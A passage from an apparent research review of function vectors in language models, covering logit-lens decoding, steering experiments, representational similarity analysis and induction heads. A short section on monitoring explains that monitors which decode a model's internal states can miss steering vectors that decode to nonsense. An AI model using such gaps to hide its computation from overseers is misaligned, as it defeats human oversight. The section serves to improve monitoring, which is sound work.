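Subtracting one inequality from the other gives $d \cdot s_{\text{hot}} > d \cdot s_{\text{cold}}$. Before the vector is added, the state for "hot" must therefore already favour "cold" more than the state for "cold" does. The reverse is true in a model that tends to repeat the query, so even an inexact offset fails unless another part of the model has already computed the antonym.

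The proof does not rule out every linear operation. Reversing a direction is linear and could swap "hot" and "cold", and the antonym heads with negative eigenvalues might do this. But the model would need to reverse the direction only when the function vector is present, so the vector's effect would depend on the word it is applied to. Adding a constant cannot produce this dependence.

The proof also does not apply to one-way functions. In one extra task, Merullo and colleagues asked for the opposites of words like "able", with answers like "unable". No prompt required mapping "unable" back to "able", and the argument-then-answer pattern appeared, although GPT-2 Medium got only 12 per cent of the answers right. An offset remains possible for capitals, plurals and past tenses, and the case against it needs other evidence.

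### Rebuilding the vector from its words

A function vector might also work by making a whole class of answers more likely. The country-to-capital vector could raise the scores of all capital cities, and the model could then use its existing information about Poland to pick out Warsaw. When Todd and colleagues decoded GPT-J's vectors with the logit lens, the results suggested something like this. The top words were "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris" for capitals, "received", "changed" and "killed" for the past tense, and "cards", "stocks" and "helmets" for plurals. The antonym vector gave "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy", which relate more to the idea of reversal than to any particular answer. The English-to-French vector gave meaningless fragments.

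Todd and colleagues tested whether the words were enough by using optimisation to build new vectors that decoded to the same words with almost the same probabilities. One version matched only the top 100 words, and another matched the whole vocabulary of about 50,000. They then added these vectors to GPT-J and gave it only the query, as they had with the originals.

| Task | Function vector | Rebuilt from top 100 words | Rebuilt from all words |
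|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

The top 100 words were almost useless for antonyms, capitalising and translation, which is good evidence that those vectors do more than promote a list of likely answers. The exception was naming capital cities, where a vector that promoted the right sort of city reached 58.1 per cent. This is what we would expect if the function vector only promoted likely answers, although the scores varied a lot between runs.

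The last column is harder to interpret. A vector of roughly 4,000 numbers is decoded into scores for 50,000 words, so a rebuilt vector that matches all the scores should point in nearly the same direction as the original. Its length may still differ, because the model normalises a vector before decoding it. A rebuilt vector that works well may therefore be close to a copy of the original, while poor performance may come from the wrong length or from small errors that happen to matter. For antonyms, this means we can't infer much from the gap between 48.2 and 39.6 per cent about how much of the function the words express.

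The decodings also poorly predict which vectors work. The English-to-French vector decodes to nonsense but makes GPT-J translate 44.7 per cent of the time. The vector for judging film reviews decodes to "positive" and "negative", and the one for naming an athlete's sport decodes to "basketball", "football" and "soccer". These are the answers the tasks call for, yet both vectors have almost no effect when inserted.

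Todd and colleagues also looked at which words became more likely after they inserted a function vector. When the query was "South Africa", the capital vector multiplied the probability of the first part of "Pretoria" by about 110 and that of "London" by less than four. When the query was "static", the antonym vector made "dynamic" about 40 times as likely but hardly changed the probability of "counterpart" or "lesser", two of the words it decodes to. A vector that promoted the same list of words for every query would not produce this pattern.

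But an offset could produce this result for capitals, since the starting point differs for each country. The other words that rose most for South Africa seem to be the beginnings of Johannesburg, Durban, Cape Town and Kimberley, and for Syria they included Raqqa and Aleppo. Most of these cities are not capitals, so part of what the vector does may be a general shift from a country to its cities.

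### Where in the model the vector works

When Todd and colleagues added function vectors at each layer in turn, the effect was strongest in the early and middle layers and then fell sharply to almost nothing. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the drop came after layer 48 of 80. The largest models had both the strongest effects and the steepest drops. This suggests that a function vector is more than an offset, because an offset should not need many layers after it. The residual stream carries anything added to it forward to the output, so an offset should work about as well when added late as when added early.

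The vectors that Merullo and colleagues moved show the opposite pattern. They work best in late layers and have little or no effect in early ones. Todd and colleagues take this contrast as evidence that function vectors trigger nonlinear computation in the middle of the network instead of acting directly on word vectors.

This is probably right, but the comparison is confounded by layer. The MLP vectors came from the last third of the network and most function vector heads are in the middle, so each kind works best near its source. What a direction represents can change from layer to layer, so a vector for a primitive concept might also have less effect if it were taken from a middle layer and added near the end. Testing such vectors as a control would show how much of the drop is specific to functions.

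The late-layer result also overlaps with the test of rebuilt vectors. Close to the output, a vector can do little except promote the words that the logit lens shows. Its failure there and the failure of the vectors rebuilt from the top 100 words therefore both show that the direct effect on word scores is too weak to do the task.

The two mechanisms may be successive steps of one process. Function vectors stop working at roughly the depth where the answer replaces the argument in the experiments by Merullo and colleagues. A function vector might specify which function to apply, and a later MLP might then apply it, in some tasks by adding an offset. This would explain why the vector has to arrive early. It would also allow for functions like "antonym", where the later step can't be a constant shift. Neither paper tests this link, which would require inserting a function vector and checking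 whether the later MLPs then produce the offset.

### Could a concept do the same?

Todd and colleagues conclude that the vectors are references to functions. Their results rule out a plain offset for antonyms and make it likely that later layers do much of the computation in other tasks. But this does not yet distinguish functions from primitive concepts, because a concept can also trigger nonlinear computation, as the concept of Texas did when Claude 3.5 Haiku looked up a state capital.

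The antonym vector might similarly represent "opposite" as a topic. Later layers could combine that topic with "hot" to produce "cold", because a passage about opposites that mentions "hot" is likely to mention "cold" next. On this reading, the vector is a primitive concept that happens to be useful for a task. The words it decodes to, such as "counterpart" and "negate", fit this reading at least as well as they fit the idea of a reference.

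An experiment could test whether a function vector differs from a vector for the function as a topic by comparing prompts that apply the function with prompts that only mention it. This is a proposal, not a published result. Researchers would collect the model's states on sentences that discuss opposites without asking for one, such as "The word antonym has seven letters", and subtract its average state on similar sentences about other words. They would add the resulting topic vector to a bare "hot →", at the same layer as the function vector and scaled to the same length. They would also add the function vector to a prompt that calls for a topic, such as "Today's lesson is about".

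If the topic vector produced "cold" and the function vector produced "opposites", one representation would serve both purposes. That would be strong evidence that the model stores the function the way it stores a concept, and can use it as data. If the topic vector only changed the subject of the lesson and the function vector only produced "cold", the two would be different representations, and the case that the model represents functions in a special way would be much stronger.

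A negative result would need careful controls. Li and colleagues' transfers worked reliably from only a few positions, so a topic vector could fail simply because it came from the wrong token. Researchers would therefore want to test topic vectors from several positions, and to include ordinary subjects like heat to see how well any topic transfers by this method. Davidson and colleagues' comparison of instructions with examples cannot replace this experiment, since both kinds of prompt are meant to make the model apply the function.

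### Steering where the logit lens finds no answer

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026), a single-author preprint, tests function vectors on 12 tasks in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral, six newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each task has eight templates, such as "The capital of X is", "capital(X) =" and "What is the capital of X?" Nadaf takes a vector from each template and tests it on the other seven, which gives 56 ordered pairs per task, or 4,032 across all tasks and models.

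Nadaf computed these vectors from the whole residual stream, not by summing attention head outputs. Nadaf recorded the stream at the last token of prompts with 15 correct examples and subtracted the average for prompts with 15 incorrect ones. Nadaf then added the difference to the stream at various layers and strengths and reported the best accuracy from any combination, which favours steering somewhat.

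The vectors transferred well between templates. In the base Llama model, average accuracy on antonyms was 73.8 per cent with a vector from the same template and 74.4 per cent with one from another. For the past tense, accuracy fell from 89.2 to 79.3 per cent, and for English to Spanish from 83.3 to 65.6 per cent. Similarity in style between the two templates made no measurable difference, and vectors that pointed in similar directions did not transfer noticeably better. The choice of task explained 40 to 59 per cent of the variation in transfer, and the similarity of the vectors explained at most about one percentage point more.

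But all of these templates already name the task. The model can tell from "The capital of X is" which function to apply, so the vector may only help it apply that function. Steering also worked best on tasks that a model could partly do without it. This makes the transfer results weaker evidence for a portable function than the insertions into bare queries described earlier.

Nadaf expected to find tasks where the logit lens showed the correct answer but steering failed. The reverse was more common. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering succeeded in more than 10 per cent of cases, while the correct answer was among the lens's top ten words in no more than 10 per cent of cases at any layer. Both methods succeeded in 58 combinations and neither in one. In the remaining three, the lens succeeded and steering failed, which contradicts the preprint's claim that steering beat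 the lens for every task on every model.

The most striking gap was for capitals in the base Llama model. Steering at layer 4 reached 88 per cent, while the logit lens found the answer in at most 5.6 per cent of cases. But the lens readings come from runs without steering, in which the model gave the right capital only 8 per cent of the time. At the last layer, the logit lens is the model's own output, so a low reading there mostly confirms that the unsteered model rarely named the capital. It doesn't show that the lens would fail to find the answer in a steered model.

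Nadaf also applied the lens to the steered runs, which is a fairer comparison. For capitals in the base Llama model, the lens still detected the answer in at most 7.8 per cent of cases, although the steered model usually gave it. This is odd, because an answer the model is about to output has to be visible at the last layer. The scoring probably explains it. The lens test counted only the first token of the answer, while the steering test accepted the answer anywhere in a short continuation. A continuation like "the city of Paris" would pass the steering test and fail the lens test.

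In Mistral, by contrast, steering could raise the lens score for naming an object's colour from 1.2 to 91.8 per cent. Nadaf suggests that the model families use different mechanisms: Mistral's vectors write answers into the residual stream, while the others' vectors redirect computation. But the contrast might also come from differences in how the models begin their answers, so the evidence for two mechanisms is not yet strong.

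Even those of Nadaf's vectors that steered the model with over 90 per cent accuracy decoded to fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "oman". The exception was the task of giving a word's first letter, where most of the top tokens were single characters. This conflicts with the capitals, plurals and past-tense verbs that Todd and colleagues found in GPT-J. The two studies used different models, but they also built their vectors differently. Nadaf used differences between whole states, which include much that Todd and colleagues' few selected heads leave out. Nadaf's vectors for several tasks also worked best at layers 2 to 8, where the logit lens is least reliable, as the preprint acknowledges.

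Nadaf interprets the incoherent decodings as evidence that function vectors encode instructions for a computation rather than directions towards answers. The decodings are compatible with that view, but a vector for Paris or blue from an equally early layer might decode just as badly, and the study did not include any for comparison. The readable decodings are also inconclusive, because a reference to the capital function could easily contain some information about which answers to expect.

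### What this means for monitoring

Some proposals for overseeing AI systems depend on reading a model's internal states, for instance by decoding them into words and looking for anything suspicious. Nadaf warns that such a monitor could miss a function vector, and that someone who inspected the decoding might wrongly conclude that the vector was broken. The English-to-French vector supports this warning without relying on the preprint's disputed comparison, since it decodes to nonsense but still makes GPT-J translate. A monitor could also raise false alarms, since the film-review vector decodes to sensible answers but has almost no effect.

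A monitor based on classifiers like those of Li and colleagues, or on features like those of Lindsey and colleagues, might detect a function that the logit lens misses. But classifiers need labelled examples of each function in advance, and a feature's label may describe the topic of a text without showing whether the model is applying the function. The safest way to test a new vector is still to insert it and observe what the model does.

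## Comparing representations across question formats

A question about the opposite of "hot" can be open-ended, or it can list four words and ask for the letter of the right one. Both formats involve the same relation between "hot" and "cold". If the model stores a single "opposite of", both should produce similar vectors, as with instructions and examples. Researchers can test this by comparing the vectors, without changing anything inside the model.

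### How the comparison works

*Representational similarity analysis* is a method from neuroscience for finding out which property of the inputs best explains the similarities among a set of internal vectors. Suppose a researcher has four prompts. Two contain examples of antonyms, and two contain examples of categories, such as "apple → fruit". One prompt of each kind is open-ended and the other is multiple-choice. The researcher runs all four through a model, records one attention head's output at the last token, and computes the cosine similarity of every pair of outputs. This is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. With invented numbers, the result might be

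$$S = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0.70 & 0.30 & 0.10 \\ 0.70 & 1 & 0.15 & 0.40 \\ 0.30 & 0.15 & 1 & 0.65 \\ 0.10 & 0.40 & 0.65 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The rows and columns stand for antonym open-ended, antonym multiple-choice, category open-ended and category multiple-choice, in that order. If only the relation mattered to this head, the matrix would instead be

$$D = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

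Both matrices are symmetric, and their diagonals only compare each prompt with itself, so the six entries below the diagonal contain all the information. The researcher ranks these entries in each matrix from lowest to highest, giving tied entries the average of the ranks they occupy.

| Pair of prompts | Entry in S | Rank | Entry in D | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open, antonym choice | 0.70 | 6 | 1 | 5.5 |
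| Category open, category choice | 0.65 | 5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Antonym choice, category choice | 0.40 | 4 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Antonym open, category open | 0.30 | 3 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Antonym choice, category open | 0.15 | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Antonym open, category choice | 0.10 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |

The head's score is the correlation between the two columns of ranks, known as Spearman's rank correlation. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the ranks of pair $i$, whose average is 3.5 in both columns, then

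$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - 3.5)(b_i - 3.5)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - 3.5)^2 \, \sum_i (b_i - 3.5)^2}} = \frac{12}{\sqrt{17.5 \times 12}} \approx 0.83$$

The ties in $D$ make 0.83 the highest possible score in this example. A head that mainly tracked the format might have similarities of 0.90 and 0.80 for the pairs that share a format, 0.15 and 0.10 for those that share a relation, and 0.05 and 0.02 for those that share neither. Its score would be exactly zero, but it would score 0.83 if the expected matrix instead had ones for the pairs that share a format.

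The score depends only on the ranks of the similarities, not their sizes. The first head would still score 0.83 if its two same-relation similarities were 0.12 and 0.11 and all the others were below 0.10. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a head produces nearly the same vector for a relation in every format.

### The first search for stable heads

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, applied the method to every attention head in the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. They used three relations (antonym, category and translation), each in open-ended prompts, open-ended prompts in other languages, and multiple-choice prompts. They also built function vectors for comparison.

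In open-ended prompts, function vectors for antonyms clustered together whether the words were English or French, and those for categories formed a separate cluster. In multiple-choice prompts, the antonym and category vectors resembled each other and were orthogonal to the open-ended vectors for their own relations. The choice of prompts for finding the heads did not cause this difference, since 89 of the top 100 heads stayed the same when Opiełka and colleagues repeated the patching with antonyms in all three formats.

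Opiełka and colleagues found different heads when they used representational similarity analysis. The best head scored 0.75 across the three relations, where the maximum possible score is about 0.82 because of ties. They added up the outputs of the three highest-scoring heads and called the sum a *concept vector*, although it represents a function rather than a primitive concept. Concept vectors for the same relation had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

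On the open-ended prompts, the concept vectors clustered by relation even for the 132 questions that the model answered incorrectly. The model had apparently represented the relation correctly but failed to produce the right word, although some of these questions may have had several good answers.

With this method, Opiełka and colleagues found nothing comparable for "previous" and "next". They asked the models for the next item in familiar lists, such as the days of the week, and for the item that follows an asterisk in a row of words or letters. No head scored above 0.16 for these relations, although the larger model answered 98 per cent of the list questions and 62 per cent of the asterisk questions correctly. They conclude that the models lack a general representation of "next", and they connect this to the larger model's failure to continue sequences in a shuffled alphabet. But recalling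 that Tuesday follows Monday is quite different from reading what follows an asterisk, so the model may treat them as two functions even though English uses the same word for both.

### Seven relations in three formats

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, ICLR 2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale. It covered seven relations: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. Each appeared in open-ended English, open-ended French and multiple-choice English, with 50 prompts per combination. This gave 1,050 prompts and about 550,000 pairs to compare for every head. The models were the same two Llamas and the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5. This time, Opiełka and colleagues chose the heads for the function vectors by averaging causal effects over all three formats, so the choice did not favour open-ended questions.

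Function vectors clustered more by question format than by relation. In the larger Llama, function vectors from prompts of the same question type had an average similarity of 0.90, even though they covered seven relations. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors clustered mainly by relation but retained some information about the format, with an average similarity of 0.55 within a question type.

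Opiełka and colleagues tested whether the function vectors cluster by format because multiple-choice answers are letters and open-ended answers are words. They listed the options without letters and had the model reply with the chosen word. The vectors still clustered by format, so choosing from a list seems to put these heads in a different state from producing a word unaided.

The heads that cause the answer and the heads that encode the relation stably were mostly different. The top 20 heads on each ranking had one head in common in one Llama model and none in the other, and four and one in the two Qwen models. The rankings overlapped more further down. In the smaller Llama, the top 100 heads on each ranking had 28 in common, while two random selections of 100 from its 1,024 heads would share about ten. Both kinds of head were most common in similar layers.

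These results are compatible with the findings by Todd and colleagues and by Nadaf that function vectors work across templates, because all of their templates were open-ended and the model always had to produce the answer itself. Function vectors seem to tolerate rewording much better than a change in the kind of question.

### Steering the answer to "salty"

Opiełka and colleagues then tested both kinds of vector on ambiguous prompts. Each prompt mixed three examples of one relation, such as antonym, with two English-to-French translations, and ended with a new word. For "salty", the larger Llama gave a probability of 49 per cent to "sa", the first part of the French "salé", and 2 per cent to the antonym "sweet". The researchers added antonym vectors from each format and recorded which tokens gained the most probability.

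| Vector | Source prompts | Largest gains in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector | Open-ended English | sweet +56, fresh +16, bland +6 |
| Function vector | Open-ended French | su +31, dou +27, frais +5 |
| Function vector | Multiple-choice | opening bracket +53, A +1 |
| Concept vector | Open-ended English | sweet +49, fresh +8, bland +3 |
| Concept vector | Open-ended French | sweet +54, fresh +9, bland +3 |
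| Concept vector | Multiple-choice | sweet +35, fresh +12, bland +4 |

The function vector from English prompts had the strongest effect on "sweet". The one from French prompts led to French antonyms. Its outputs "su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", two words for "sweet". The one from multiple-choice prompts mostly reproduced the bracket that comes before an answer letter. All three concept vectors favoured "sweet".

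The other relations broadly followed the same pattern. Function vectors usually steered more strongly when they came from open-ended English, the format of the ambiguous prompts. Concept vectors had smaller effects, but these weakened less when the vectors came from another format. To measure consistency separately from strength, Opiełka and colleagues steered each model with vectors from different formats and compared the resulting predictions using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The divergence was lower for concept vectors in all four models.

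A further experiment used prompts that mixed Spanish antonyms with translations from Spanish to English. Concept vectors taken from English prompts made the model give the Spanish antonym, such as "muerto" for "vivo". The vectors therefore strengthened the antonym relation without specifying English, and the prompt determined the language of the answer.

But concept vectors seem unable to start a task that the prompt does not already suggest. In the 2025 study, when the prompt was a query with no examples, function vectors produced the right answer about 50 per cent of the time in the smaller Llama and 58 per cent in the larger one, compared with 14 and 2 per cent for concept vectors. The ambiguous prompts already contain antonym examples, so the concept vector only has to make the model favour that task.

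The advantage of concept vectors from multiple-choice prompts is also less secure than the "salty" example suggests. In the 2025 study, both kinds of vector had almost no effect when they came from multiple-choice prompts. The later paper chose its heads from more relations and tuned the number of heads and the strength of the vectors on antonyms, the relation in the example. It lists one strength per model, ten for the larger Llama. In the 2025 study, a strength of ten worked well for concept vectors, but function vectors worked best without scaling, although they came from many more heads. Part of the surge in brackets might therefore come from scaling the function vector too much.

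### Does nearly orthogonal mean unrelated?

Low similarity between two vectors does not rule out that they share something important. Suppose that every function vector is the sum of a part for the format, $g_f$, and a part for the relation, $u_r$:

$$v_{r,f} = g_f + u_r$$

Suppose also that all these parts are orthogonal, and that $g_f$ has a squared length of 0.9 and $u_r$ a squared length of 0.1. Two different relations in the same format then have a similarity of 0.9, close to what Opiełka and colleagues measured. The same relation in two formats has a similarity of 0.1, so the two vectors look nearly orthogonal even though they contain the same $u_r$. A much larger signal for the question type could therefore hide a single representation of "opposite of". Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing would make that representation easier to see.

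Opiełka and colleagues looked for a shared part by isolating the three heads that ranked among the top ten in every format. Within multiple-choice prompts, the outputs of these heads clustered by relation, but they were nearly orthogonal to the heads' outputs on open-ended prompts. The researchers argue that a shared linear representation should be visible in the cosine similarity, but it would hardly be visible in the example above.

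A control experiment in the same study suggests that nearly orthogonal vectors from different question formats can still have some of the same effects. To check whether patching within a format had biased the search towards format-specific heads, the experiment patched head outputs from prompts in one format into corrupted prompts in another. In the larger Llama, the strongest head's average output from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the correct open-ended English answer by 23 percentage points. The increase from French to English was 41 points.

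None of the top five heads in any of the six patching directions was among the top five concept vector heads. In the four directions that ended in an open-ended prompt, three or four of the top five were the usual function vector heads. Patching into multiple-choice prompts raised the right answer by at most two points, and only one or two of these heads were in the top five, so those two directions provide little evidence either way. The control makes it unlikely that the concept vector heads score poorly on causal tests only because the original patching stayed within one format.

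### Recognising a relation and carrying it out

Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations for the split. In the first, the concept vector heads detect which relation the prompt shows, and the function vector heads help carry it out. This is consistent with the concept vectors being correct even when the model answers wrongly, and with their weakness on bare queries. In the second, the concept vector heads belong to a backup circuit that normally has little influence on the answer.

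Later evidence suggests that these heads do contribute to model performance. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, which also compares attention heads with human brain recordings, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on completing patterns such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. They scored every head again for this task, set heads to zero in order of their scores, and compared the drop in accuracy with that from removing the same number of random heads. Removing the top function vector heads reduced accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than random removal, a peak reached when 12.5 per cent of all heads were removed. For the concept vector heads, the peak was 20.7 points, at 19.5 per cent. Averaged over the first 30 per cent of heads removed, removing either type reduced accuracy more than random removal in every model.

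If the concept vector heads were only a backup, removing them should do little harm while the main circuit is intact. However, the two rankings may share many heads when each covers a fifth of the model, so some of the damage could come from removing function vector heads. The random heads also did not come from matching layers, so some of the damage could come from losing so many heads in the same part of the network. The safer conclusion is that heads that encode the relation stably do contribute to the answer, but less than the heads that patching selects.

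Todd and colleagues view function vectors as references, whereas Opiełka and colleagues compare the concept vector to a pointer and say that function vectors store content directly. The French words and the brackets show that function vectors carry surface details that a pure reference to "opposite of" would not need. But a function vector produces different answers for different queries, so it may be closer to a reference to a more specific procedure, such as "give the opposite in French".

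### The missing comparison with primitive concepts

Function vectors and concept vectors both represent functions. Concept vectors encode which relation holds, while function vectors lead the model to apply it. Because both represent functions, this difference does not show that functions and primitive concepts have different kinds of representation. Primitive concepts might also have separate representations for these two roles.

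A direct test would keep the relation fixed and vary the primitive concept. Researchers could write many questions whose answer is Paris, blue or lemon and ask them in the same three formats, varying the letter of the correct option so that no letter always matched one answer. They would score each head by how stably it encodes the answer and by how much patching it changes the answer, then measure the overlap. They would also need to record states at the concept's own token, because the model prepares its output at the last token. If the causal vectors for Paris changed with the format and came from different heads than the stable ones, the split between causal and stable heads would be a general feature of these models. If the same heads held both the stable and the causal vectors for Paris but not for "opposite of", functions would be represented differently from primitive concepts. Nobody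 appears to have published this test.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) ran the closest causal experiment, in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. They gave Llama 2 7B one prompt to translate "book" from German to Italian and another to translate "lemon" from French to Chinese. They then copied the residual stream at the last token from the first run into the second, one layer at a time. When they copied it at early layers, the model still gave "lemon" in Chinese. At layers 12 to 16 it gave "limone", Italian for "lemon", and at later layers "libro", Italian for "book". The target language, which is part of the function, therefore reached the last token at an earlier layer than the primitive concept did.

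Dumas and colleagues also moved the concept alone. When they replaced the states at the last token of the word to be translated, from an early layer upwards, the model gave the Chinese word for "book". Averaging the states for "book" over five language pairs made the right answer more likely, but averaging over different prompts in the same pair did not. The averaged states also worked when the model had to define the word rather than translate it, with similar results whether they came from translation or definition prompts.

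In Dumas and colleagues' experiments, a primitive concept has a representation that affects the answer and works across languages and two kinds of prompt. This might suggest that primitive concepts are more stable than functions, but the comparison is uneven because the experiments replaced the whole state at one position over many layers, not just the outputs of a few heads. They also included no multiple-choice questions, the format in which function vectors changed most.

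*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) used the same translation task to compare sets of attention heads. It identified "concept induction heads", which copy the meaning of whole words. Unlike the concept vector heads of Opiełka and colleagues, these heads carry primitive concepts. In Llama 2 7B, patching their outputs from a Spanish–Italian prompt into a Japanese–Chinese prompt changed the meaning of the model's answer but left it in Chinese. Patching the outputs of function vector heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian prompt changed the answer's language to English but kept its meaning.

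This only partly separates a function from its argument. In both Llama models that Feucht and colleagues tested, the same head topped both rankings. The patched outputs might also encode the name of a language instead of the operation of translating, as with the English-to-French function vector.

The forum post *the imposters among us function vectors that ace every check* informally tests whether functions such as "three months later" lie on a circle in a model's activations, as the months themselves do. In Llama 3.2 3B, the vectors for shifts of different lengths did not form a circle, whether built by Todd and colleagues' method or by Hendel and colleagues'. They shared one component that made up 80 to 95 per cent of each vector, with a small correction for the number of months. This resembles the large shared component in the function vectors of Opiełka and colleagues. The post suggests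 that months and shifts differ in geometry because of the training data, which mentions all the months fairly evenly but shifts of one month far more often than shifts of seven.

When the examples in each prompt contained only about three different months, the resulting vectors usually made the model name a month next to the one in the query, whatever shift the examples showed. These vectors still passed the usual tests, and even the worst set raised average accuracy from 8 to 26 per cent, partly because a neighbouring month is sometimes the right answer. Vectors from prompts that used all twelve months did better, but the model still sometimes named a neighbouring month instead of the correct one. The missing circle may therefore reflect how poorly these vectors capture the shifts, as well as how the model represents them.

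## Which attention heads carry functions

To turn "hot" into "cold", a model has to bring "hot" to the position where it answers and apply the function "opposite of". If functions and primitive concepts are different kinds of object inside a transformer, different attention heads might handle these two operations. Todd and colleagues found heads that matter for the function, but they averaged each head's output over many queries, so their method can't show whether the same heads also carry the input word.

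### Heads that copy

The best-understood attention heads are *induction heads*, which only continue repeated text by copying what came next earlier. Suppose a document contains the name "Marta Quill" and the model later reaches a second "Marta". In an early layer, a previous-token head has already recorded in the state at "Quill" that the token before it was "Marta". At the second "Marta", an induction head matches this information, attends to "Quill" and raises the score of "Quill" as the next token. The mechanism doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so it also works on nonsense.

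Researchers use nonsense to find these heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, gave models a random sequence of 50 tokens, $r_1$ to $r_{50}$, followed by a second copy, $r'_1$ to $r'_{50}$. A head's induction score is the attention it pays, from each token in the second copy, to the token that came next in the first:

$$S_I = \sum_{i=1}^{50} A(r'_i \to r_{i+1})$$

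$A$ is the attention weight, and dividing the sum by the head's total attention gives a score between 0 and 1.

An induction head copies tokens from earlier in the prompt, so it can't complete "big → small, fast → slow, hot →" with "cold", which doesn't appear there. Researchers find function vector heads by running the patching test on shuffled prompts. A head can score highly on both the induction score, which measures where it attends, and the function vector score, which measures what its output does.

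### Removing each kind of head

Induction heads form abruptly early in training, at about the time models get better at using earlier text. Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022, on this basis, that induction heads drive in-context learning in general. Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They averaged each head's function vector score over 37 of Todd and colleagues' tasks, and took the top 2 per cent of heads by induction score and by function vector score as the clearest cases of each type.

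In seven models, no head was in the top 2 per cent for both induction and function vector scores. In the other five, the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. But the two scores were related. In most models, the top function vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors. Removing induction heads could therefore also damage the function vector mechanism.

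*Ablation* means removing a component's contribution to see what the model can no longer do. Yin and Steinhardt replaced the output of each selected head with its average over all tasks, which removes the head's task-specific contribution. For this experiment, they selected function vector heads by their scores on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others.

Yin and Steinhardt found that removing function vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the gap grew with model size. Removing induction heads still did more harm than removing random ones. But when they spared the induction heads that also ranked in the top 2 per cent for function vectors, removing the rest was about as harmful as removing random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function vector heads still did serious damage when they spared those that were also top induction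 heads. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

Olsson and colleagues had reached a different conclusion partly because they measured in-context learning differently. They compared a model's prediction error on the 500th token of a text with its error on the 50th. When Yin and Steinhardt used this measure on models with at least 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads, although the difference shrank in larger models. Ordinary text contains a lot of repetition, so copying lowers the error. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) reported in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* that 31.7 per cent of tokens in their training text completed a pair that had already occurred in the same context.

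### Whether function heads grow out of copying heads

Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight training checkpoints from each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function vector heads appeared around step 16,000, and their scores then rose gradually until the end of training. Many heads that ended up as function vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function vector scores rose, but no function vector heads turned into induction heads.

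Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures. Induction might be a stepping stone to the more complex function vector mechanism, which then replaces it. Or the heads might combine induction with something else, and their induction scores might fall only because their attention becomes more varied. They favour the first conjecture because heads with high function vector scores and low induction scores matter a great deal for accuracy. But they acknowledge that this conjecture doesn't explain the function vector heads that never had high induction scores.

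Şahin and colleagues tested whether models need to learn copying first. They trained two models, each with a billion parameters, on the same text. One was trained normally, and the other received no training signal on tokens it could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier match. By the end of training, the second model was 66 per cent less accurate than the first at continuing repeated random sequences. The loss of training signal doesn't explain this gap, because a control model that received no signal on the same number of randomly chosen tokens scored 93.5 per cent after 5,000 steps, compared with 93.7 for the normal model and 13.3 for the one trained without copying.

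The model with weakened copying still learned functions. On 34 tasks that require a model to produce answers from its own knowledge, it averaged 19.5 per cent, against 20.6 for the normal model. Some of these tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears among the examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues removed examples containing the right answer, the normal model fell to 15.1 per cent, while the model with weakened copying scored 22.1. The model with weakened copying still developed function vector heads, and they mattered for its answers.

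This counts against the stronger form of the stepping-stone conjecture, in which function vector heads need a full-strength induction stage. A weaker form remains possible because the second model still had some induction heads, though fewer and weaker ones. The main results come from one training run of each kind.

### Induction over variables

Induction may be related to functions in another way, if a model can run a similar procedure on something more abstract than tokens. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for such a procedure in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They gave it two complete examples of a pattern, ABA or ABB, and an incomplete third, all made of randomly chosen English tokens. The model completed 95 per cent of the patterns correctly. A prompt with the ABA pattern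 might be

cat dog cat, sun pen sun, key map

and the right continuation is "key". Yang and colleagues propose that three groups of heads produce it:

- In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* act at the last word of each example. At the second "cat", they compare the word with the earlier ones and attend to the matching first "cat". They copy its place in the example, not its identity, so the state at the second "cat" now represents something like "same as the first item", which is the variable A. The same happens at the second "sun".
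- In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* act at the end of the prompt. They attend to the last word of each complete example and bring the variable A forward as the prediction for what comes next.
- In later layers, *retrieval heads* find the word that has the role A in the incomplete example. That word is "key", and they raise its score.

To separate variables from words, Yang and colleagues constructed a second prompt with the ABB pattern:

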